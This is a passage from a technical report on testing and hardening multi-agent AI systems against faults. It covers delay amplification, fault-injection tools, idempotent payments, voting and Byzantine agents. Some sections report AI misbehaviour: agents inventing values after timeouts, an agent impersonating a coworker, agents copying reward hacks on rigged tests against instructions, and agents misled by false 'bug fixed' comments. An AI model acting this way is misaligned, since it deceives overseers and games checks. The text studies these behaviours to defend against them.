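A delay is the simplest fault to inject, and its effect is surprisingly hard to measure. Seyedghorban and colleagues added one second either to the first model call or to the planner's message to the coder. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition, and calculated

amplification = extra running time / injected delay

An amplification of 1 means that a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

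| System | Delayed step | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy planner and coder | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Taken literally, this result means that delaying one message by one second made ChatDev almost a minute slower on average. The researchers interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through many later steps. But a delay doesn't change the text of any message, so it can add much more than a second only indirectly, for example by causing a timeout and a retry. ChatDev's running time also varies without any fault, since its agents may hold one more round of review in one run than in the next. Because the injected delay is only one second, each second of that variation counts as one unit of amplification.

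Suppose ChatDev's running time has a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard deviation of 60 × √(2/5), or about 38 seconds, so a single task could easily show an amplification of 38 even if the delay had no effect. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces this uncertainty to about 7. A mean of 59.2 would then be far too large to be chance, but a median of 6.6 would be indistinguishable from an ordinary one-second slowdown. If the standard deviation of the running time were instead over four minutes, chance could explain the mean as well.

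Seyedghorban and colleagues report neither the spread of running times nor a comparison of one set of baseline runs with another, so readers can't tell how much of the 59.2 is a real effect. There is reason to doubt it, because the mean is nine times the median, which suggests that a few very long runs dominate the mean. The message delay also has a worse mean than the model delay but a better median. If the provider was slower on the day of the faulty runs, that would have affected all the tasks, and averaging over tasks would not remove the effect.

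Two additions would settle whether the extra time comes from a cascade or from ordinary variation. One is to calculate the "amplification" between two sets of fault-free runs, interleaved in time with the faulty ones. The other is to inject delays of one, ten and thirty seconds. The extra time should grow with the delay if there is a cascade, but would stay about the same if it is ordinary variation.

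### Why single agents seem to cope so well

Single agents often score close to the maximum in fault tests, while some chains of agents fail 97% of the time. One reason for the difference is that many of those tests use explicit faults. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded each agent's run with working tools, then replayed it with one tool response changed. Five single-agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 scenarios for each kind of explicit fault, such as timeouts, error codes and refused permissions. For outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the averages were 4.2 to 5.2.

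In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five set-ups presented the figure as current. Adding automatic retries to the weakest agent raised its success on timeouts from 30% to 100%. Retries don't fix outdated data, because the tool returns the same figure each time, and the agent's score on this fault stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 whatever the researchers added.

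The tests also differ in what counts as success. In *AgentCheck*, an agent passes a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the problem and does not invent a value, whereas Zhou and colleagues required the agent to complete the task. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, automatic retries cleared most of the injected faults before the agent saw them.

Even explicit errors can do serious damage if they are permanent. Iannillo and colleagues injected permanent faults, most of them explicit errors, so no retry could succeed. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. When a retry would work, a model may not attempt it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary error that a second call would have fixed. Five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five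 never did. Moving the error into a new message after the failed call and adding a sentence of guidance raised task success with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by 14 percentage points on one benchmark of explicit errors.

In a multi-agent team, an error that one agent sees can be hidden from the next. Suppose `get_rate` times out and the coder writes a rate from memory into the script. The reviewer then receives an ordinary program with a plausible number in it. Testing the coder alone would show how it handled the timeout, but only a test of the whole team would show whether any agent noticed the invented rate. A test that injects a fault at a tool call should therefore check the next message as well as the final total.

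### AgentChaos and FLARE

AgentChaos is a free software package that alters the replies an agent receives from its model provider. It intercepts them in the network code, so the agents need no changes. Its 65 ready-made configurations include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length and garbled text. Each can occur once, on every call, in a burst or at random.

Its developers tested four multi-agent systems and one single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder, which passes work from one agent to the next, lost 34 to 49 percentage points of its success rate, averaged over the faults. The other three multi-agent systems lost 7 to 25. Cut-off replies did the most harm, because the systems tended to retry after a crash but accepted a cut-off reply as complete. Existing diagnostic methods recognised this fault only 4.3% of the time.

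On one programming benchmark, how the systems rank depends on which of four models they use. MapCoder is always the most fragile, but the order of the other three changes. Of those three, the debating team lost the most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The developers' own figures therefore do not support their conclusion that the ranking is the same with all four models.

With AgentChaos, someone has to choose which faults to inject. Fuzzing instead runs a program under many varied conditions to find faults nobody thought of. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing to teams of agents.

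1. A language model reads the system's source code and writes down what each agent should do, which orders of speaking are valid and when the run should end.
2. The program picks a starting case and changes an agent's temperature, its model or, where the design allows it, the order in which the agents begin. The user's task stays the same, so the written expectations still apply.
3. It runs the system and measures coverage, which is the share of the listed behaviors and speaking orders that any test has reached so far.
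4. If coverage rises, the program uses similar changes more often. If not, it uses them less.
5. One language-model agent looks for violations in the logs, and another checks its findings.

FLARE reported 56 failures of this kind and five crashes in 16 small open-source applications. In one team of agents that makes videos, the last agent had to take two turns in a row, one to produce the video and one to end the run. The configuration didn't allow any agent to do this, so the team could never stop. Three older fuzzing tools each found between two and six crashes but none of the other failures, which they were not built to recognise.

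The count depends on which model reads the logs. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro raised it from 56 to 67. People checked the written expectations and found 61 of 64 correct, but language models judged the failures. A developer should reproduce each reported failure before fixing it.

### How realistic injected faults are

Most researchers choose faults by hand, so the mix may have little to do with the failures that occur in real use. Iannillo and colleagues tried to base theirs on evidence from 57,240 discussions of bugs and changes, collected from 1,774 public MCP projects. They had a language model classify the failures that users described. Of the failures they could use, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent.

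Even this mix probably underrepresents brief outages and silent errors, because people report bugs that they notice and can reproduce. The researchers call the result a stress test for this reason. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that actually occurred in their runs were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment shows almost nothing about how agents handle a service that fails now and then.

A realistic network fault can be useless for testing agents if its effects never reach them. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network connection in 3,600 runs, for example by dropping or corrupting packets. In 36% of the runs, no recorded symptom reached the agents. This was usually the case when packets were corrupted, and corruption never produced an altered message that an agent accepted. To test how agents handle altered content, a builder has to change the message after the network has delivered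 it.

Silent faults are the hardest to imitate. Swapping words at random may create nonsense that an agent notices at once, while a real outdated exchange rate looks normal. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write plausible errors, but these may still differ from the errors that agents make. In the failure-attribution tests, tools found injected errors much more easily than natural ones, which suggests that the two do differ. A team's own stored failures are a better source. For example, the owner of the invoice team could inject the exact five-item list that the planner once produced.

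Most tests also inject one fault at a time, but a real outage may make several services unavailable at once. AgentChaos includes combined faults, such as a truncated reply with a misleading status, and some of these lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 percentage points.

For these reasons, the failure rate in a fault test doesn't predict the failure rate in use. To estimate how many runs each fault will cause to fail in use, the owner has to multiply the increase in failure rate it causes in tests by how often it occurs. Suppose the traces show that `get_rate` times out in 5% of runs and that the planner's list reaches the coder incomplete in 1%. In the fault tests, a timeout adds 4 percentage points to the failure rate and an incomplete list adds 70. Timeouts then cause 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of runs to fail, and incomplete lists cause 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.7%. The owner should repair the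 handoff first, even though timeouts are five times as common.

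## Designing the system to survive faults

Once fault tests have shown which faults do the most harm, the owner of the invoice team can add ways to recover from them, but every recovery mechanism can itself cause a failure.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout: stop waiting after a set time | An agent or tool never answers | The system abandons work that was nearly finished, or already done |
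| Retry: make the call again | A brief outage or a lost message | An action happens twice, or a struggling service receives even more requests |
| Idempotency key: label an action so that a service performs it only once | Duplicate payments, orders or emails | The service ignores a second action that the user wanted |
| Checkpoint: save the state and resume from it | A crash late in a long run | The system restores the error too, or repeats actions taken since |
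| Circuit breaker: block calls to a service after repeated failures | Retries pile up on a broken service | A service stays blocked after it has recovered |
| Validation at a handoff: check work before the next agent uses it | Incomplete or altered work | Good work goes back for revision again and again |
| Escalation: ask a person to decide | A case that no agent can settle | Long delays, or approval out of habit |

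Retries multiply when several layers of a system make them. Suppose the orchestrator runs the coder up to three times, the coder calls `get_rate` up to three times, and the network library sends each call up to three times. A broken exchange-rate service could then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one rate. It is safer to retry at only one layer and to wait longer before each new attempt.

A circuit breaker limits the damage if the service stays down. After five failures in a row, for example, the program could block calls to `get_rate` for a minute, then let one test call through and resume if it succeeds. Meanwhile, the coder has to receive a clear message that no rate is available, or it may write one in from memory. The orchestrator also has to reject any script that contains a rate.

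### Paying an invoice exactly once

Suppose the company also lets a payment agent pay approved invoices.

1. The agent asks the bank to pay €1,200 for invoice 4417.
2. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives.
3. The call times out, and the agent cannot tell whether the bank paid.
4. The agent tries again, and the bank pays another €1,200.

To prevent this, AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* recommends idempotency keys. Each payment gets its own key, which the program sends with every attempt. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first payment without moving any more money.

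Agents make this harder because the model writes the request anew each time (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The first request might describe the payment as "March hosting, invoice 4417" and the second as "Invoice 4417 (hosting)". If the program computes the key from this text, the two keys differ and the bank pays twice. Ordinary code should build the key from facts that identify the payment, such as the supplier's number and the invoice number. The bank should reject a repeated key that comes with a different amount, because the mismatch means the agent has misread the invoice at least once.

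The key also has to stay the same after a restart. Wang and colleagues cite checkpoint systems in which a restored agent can repeat a payment because its restored memory dates from before the payment. A random key stored only in that memory would be lost too, but the agent can generate the same key again if it is built from the invoice number.

If the bank does not accept keys, the program can search for a payment with that invoice number before it tries again. If it finds none, the bank may still be processing the first payment, so the program should wait or ask a person. Keys do not prevent a duplicate payment if the supplier sends the same bill under two invoice numbers. The team can test the system by deliberately dropping the bank's confirmation and counting the payments.

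### What a checkpoint cannot undo

Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs from the Who&When and MAST collections and record where each error entered and what could have stopped it. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored system would follow again.

Restoring an agent's memory from a checkpoint also doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for a file location through the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint would leave the account renamed, so the system needs a compensating action, one that reverses the original action, such as changing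 the name back. A refund can compensate for a wrong payment, but no action can recall an email that someone has read. Irreversible actions should therefore come at the end of a run, after all the checks.

Recovery also needs a trigger. In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. These figures come from one model's reading, and nobody replayed the runs to check whether a restore would have worked.

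A simple text search of the 58 longer Who&When runs found 26 in which a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding program then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. The fallback answer hid what would otherwise have been a visible crash. A program that falls back on a default answer should always label it as one.

### Checks at handoffs and escalation

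AAIF gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to change the address on account 123. A support ticket contains a typo, so the agent changes account 132, and the database reports success. AAIF recommends that the model propose the action and that separate software compare it with what the user approved. The software can also issue a permission that covers one change to one account and then expires. For the invoice team, that would be permission to pay invoice 4417 once, up to €1,200.

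A check should rely on evidence, not an agent's assurances. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added a comment to faulty code stating that "the bug had been corrected". The comment could mislead agents in all six systems studied into accepting the code. The invoice team's reviewer should run the script on invoices with a known total, and the orchestrator could remove the coder's comments first.

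When a check fails repeatedly, someone has to decide what happens next. AAIF recommends passing a case to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, and cancelling the agent's pending replies once that person answers. Stated confidence is a weak trigger, because even for the most accurate agent in Princeton University's tests, it barely distinguished successes from failures. Disagreement between agents, a payment above a set limit or a third failed attempt would be easier to verify. Ordinary code should enforce these rules, because a faulty agent may not pass the case to a person.

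Reviewers' time limits how often a system can escalate requests to people. If the system handles 1,000 requests a month and escalates 20% of them, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. The system's owner also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to an escalation, and for payments the safe choice is not to pay.

### Measuring recovery time

Recovery time is the time from a fault until the system works correctly again, and engineers call its average the mean time to recovery, or MTTR. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts it to agents whose reasoning has gone off course although their programs are still running. The recovery time for one fault has three parts:

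Δ*T* = *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(execute)

MTTR-A is the average of Δ*T* over all recoveries. For the invoice team, detection is likely to take up most of that time. If the accountant notices a wrong total after two weeks and the team corrects it in an hour, halving the repair time saves 30 minutes, while a nightly check of the total could save almost two weeks.

In Or's description, recovery time starts when the system detects the fault but also includes the time taken to detect it, so anyone using the measure has to choose one starting point. The moment the fault occurred is more informative. Undetected faults have no recovery time, so the average should appear alongside the share of failures that went undetected.

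To test the measure, Or simulated 200 runs. A program searched a collection of news articles and declared a fault when the best match was too unlike the query, or occasionally at random. It then chose one of four recovery actions.

| Recovery action | Median time | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 4.5 s | 42 |
| Make a new plan | 5.9 s | 93 |
| Return to an earlier state | 7.0 s | 44 |
| Ask a person to approve | 12.2 s | 21 |

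The program simulated how long each decision and action took, so the ranking reflects the delays built into the program. A real person would rarely respond within 12 seconds. The simulation shows that a tracing system can calculate the measure, but it doesn't show how quickly real agents recover or whether their answers are right afterwards.

The median recovery took 6.21 seconds, and the average time between faults was 6.73 seconds. Or subtracts the ratio of these numbers from 1, which gives 0.077, and concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time recovering. His own formula for uptime gives a very different answer:

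6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) ≈ 0.52

The simulated system was therefore recovering about 48% of the time.

### Three agents and a vote

Instead of detecting an error and recovering from it, a system can try to outvote it. Suppose three agents each calculate the invoice total, and the system delivers the answer that at least two of them give. Let *q* be the chance that one agent fails. If the agents fail independently, the chance that two or more fail is

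3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

There are three ways to pick the two agents that fail, and the last term covers the case in which all three fail. With *q* = 0.10, the result is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for one agent.

The agents may also fail together. If the planner's list lacks the currency conversion, for example, three coders who work from it will probably all produce the same wrong total. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and redundancy cannot mask it. Suppose half of each agent's 10% comes from a shared cause, so *c* = 0.05. The chance that an agent fails separately when the shared cause is absent is *r* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.053. The vote then fails with probability

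*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*r*² (1 − *r*) + *r*³) ≈ 5.8%

The voter, the program or model that compares the answers, can also fail. If the agents fail independently but the voter fails 5% of the time, the system fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7% of the time.

| Arrangement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10% |
| Vote, independent agents, perfect voter | 2.8% |
| Vote, half of each agent's failures shared | 5.8% |
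| Vote, independent agents, voter fails 5% of the time | 7.7% |
| Vote, with both problems | 10.5% |

With both problems, three agents and a voter do slightly worse than one agent alone and cost more than three times as much. A program can compare three totals almost perfectly, but comparing three scripts would require a model to judge whether they are equivalent. It is therefore better to vote on results that ordinary code can compare. A wrong total also wins the vote only if at least two agents produce it. If all three totals differ, the system can escalate the case, so some of the 2.8% would be visible failures.

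Voting is also less useful when some agents are more reliable than others. If three agents fail independently and two of them each fail 10% of the time, a majority vote is more reliable than the third agent alone only if the third fails more than about 1.2% of the time. Below that rate, the two weaker agents outvote the third when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.

### Voting on chemical hazards

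*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting with real models. The system reads a page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard codes for a substance. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the researchers excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. The vote kept each code that a majority of the models reported, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the official record.

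No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. The table shows the runs on the other seven substances and the estimated failure rate if 80% of requests are about substances with several codes.

| System | Failures with several codes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05%–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2%–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9%–37.7% |
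| Vote of all three | 1 of 70 | 1.2%–5.0% |

The vote was far better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best. It corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining case, a server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one had left out a code. A team that uses voting should therefore test what happens when a model's answer is missing.

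Tunctürk and colleagues also estimated that a voter that fails 5% of the time would raise the failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

The main limit on these results is that they cover only nine substances, which the researchers picked by hand. Repeating a page ten times adds little new information. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 came from three. When the researchers counted each substance once, the estimated ranges for GPT-5-mini and the vote both stretched from below 1% to above 30%, so the test cannot distinguish them. It also cannot show how independently the models fail. No two models failed together in any run, when about three such runs would be expected if failures were independent, but with so few substances this could easily be luck.

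An owner who knows which model is best should compare the results of any vote with the results of that model alone. Voting is more attractive when the owner doesn't know which model is best, or when an unannounced update might make the best model worse.

### Byzantine faults

Voting also relies on faulty agents not deliberately misleading the others. In a Byzantine fault, a component can behave in any way, including sending different false information to different agents. Under the classical theory, a group can guarantee agreement despite such faults only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty agents.

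*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports that groups of language-model agents can reach the right answer even when most members are faulty. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence score, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version of the method asks agents to state their confidence, and another estimates it from the model's internal activations. With the second version, groups of seven answered every question correctly even when six members were Byzantine (faulty in arbitrary ways).

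However, these six "malicious" agents were copies of a weaker model answering honestly, such as six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment on school mathematics, groups with six such agents started with 63% to 71% of their answers correct. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the weaker ones must have been right at least 57% of the time.

A real attacker could exploit the method by always claiming a confidence of 1.00, which would beat six honest agents that claimed 0.95. Reading confidence from internal activations would make this harder, but it requires access to each model's weights. The test also used only ten questions for each kind of task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. By the rule for clean tests, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

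The classical limit guarantees agreement whatever the faulty members do. Zheng and colleagues measured how often groups happened to reach the right answer when some members were less capable, so their result does not overturn that limit. A team with agents from outside organisations still needs signatures, narrow permissions and independent checks.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

Agents that read one another's work may no longer fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the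 faulty test pass anyway.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of one another's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The automatic check had accepted the cheat because it passed the visible tests.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating may have persisted because the record showed agents a working method as well as apparent permission to use it.

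Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, with nothing marking it as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to cheating neighbours after the start.

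Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. In records without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no colleague objected, 12 cheated when one colleague posted a warning in the team's chat, and 2 cheated when two colleagues posted warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems that agents could pass only by cheating, so the figures do not predict how often agents copy cheats in ordinary work, or how readily they copy honest mistakes.

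Several precautions follow for a team that shares its work.

- Mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.
- Deliver warnings to the whole team before any decision to accept.
- Keep agents that will vote apart until each has submitted an answer.
- Start each new task in a fresh conversation. On a second problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 39% of new agents that received only the earlier agent's notes. The rate was 32% among agents that had seen no cheat.

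Removing rejected cheats from the record may also help, but Vaid did not test it.

### Choosing a topology

Two studies appear to disagree about which topology survives faults best, but they injected different faults and used the same names for different designs. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies lost 5.5% of their performance when one agent was faulty, compared with 10.5% for flat groups and 23.7% for chains. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time and hierarchies 3.2%.

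| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One agent writes wrong content, and every message arrives | A message is lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date |
| "Hierarchy" | A judge or critic sees answers from several agents | A supervisor depends on one worker |
| "Flat" | Agents talk to one another, with no one in charge | A chain with a direct link from the worker to the final agent |
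| Best design | Hierarchy | Flat |
| Likely reason | The judge can compare several versions of an answer | A second copy of the evidence avoids the fault |

In both cases, the deciding agent could see a second version of the information, which the fault had not affected. Neither result shows that hierarchies or flat groups are better in general. A hierarchy with one worker has no protection if that worker's message is lost, and an extra link does not help if it carries the same wrong answer.

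The ranking from Huang and colleagues is also less certain than it looks. They tested only two existing systems for each topology, and these differed in their prompts, roles and number of agents. The three topologies ranked in the same order with both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors, but the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchies' losses as 12.1% and 9.2% instead of 5.5%. The task mattered as much as the topology, since average losses ranged from 4.7% in translation to 22.6% in writing code.

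In both hierarchies, the faulty agent was a worker, never the judge or critic, so the 5.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of a faulty agent at the top. Huang and colleagues compared a faulty worker with a faulty agent that assigned the tasks in one chain and one flat group, and the agent assigning tasks did more harm in both. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) similarly argues that the orchestrator is the bottleneck in systems that have one, and that its collapse explains much of their fragility.

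Checks can make up for a weak topology. Huang and colleagues told every agent in a three-agent chain to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that corrected messages. The chain solved 76.2% of its programming problems normally, 43.3% with a faulty coder, and 75.0% with the faulty coder and both checks. The study's claim that the checks recover up to 96.4% of lost performance comes from this one case.

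Software can also search for a topology. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, trained one model to predict how well a design would withstand failures and another to generate designs that score well. They found that resilience depends on the agents' prompts as well as their connections, so a new topology needs new prompts too.

For the invoice team, a reasonable design is a hierarchy with a few extra links. Ordinary code would do the orchestrator's routine work, because it follows instructions exactly. Two coders would calculate the total without seeing each other's scripts. The reviewer would receive both results, the user's original request and the invoices, so that it could catch an error in the planner's list even if both coders had relied on it.

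### Whether a team is worth having

Adding agents uses resources that a single agent could have used to do the job better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, giving both roughly the same computing budget. On average, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), but the result depended heavily on the task.

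With an orchestrator, the success rate in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1% because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked separately and then combined their outputs did worst, succeeding 17.0% of the time compared with 56.8% for the single agent. Each step in the task depended on the one before, so dividing the work used up the budget without improving the results.

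The study's most quoted error figures are that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

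Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for an exact threshold is weak, because the statistical term behind it was no longer clearly significant when the researchers allowed for the small number of benchmarks. There are also exceptions above and below 45%. A team that debated its answers did 5.6% better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On command-line tasks, adding an orchestrator lowered performance by 19.2%, even though a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

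On a web-search benchmark in the same study, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three model families. The advice to put the strongest model in charge therefore doesn't always hold, so a builder should test both arrangements.

Kim and colleagues did not inject faults, so a team that gains nothing in their comparison might still survive a lost message or a bad answer better than a single agent would. The fair test for the invoice team is to give a single agent the same budget, tools and independent checks, then inject the same faults into both systems. The team is worth keeping only if it delivers more correct totals.
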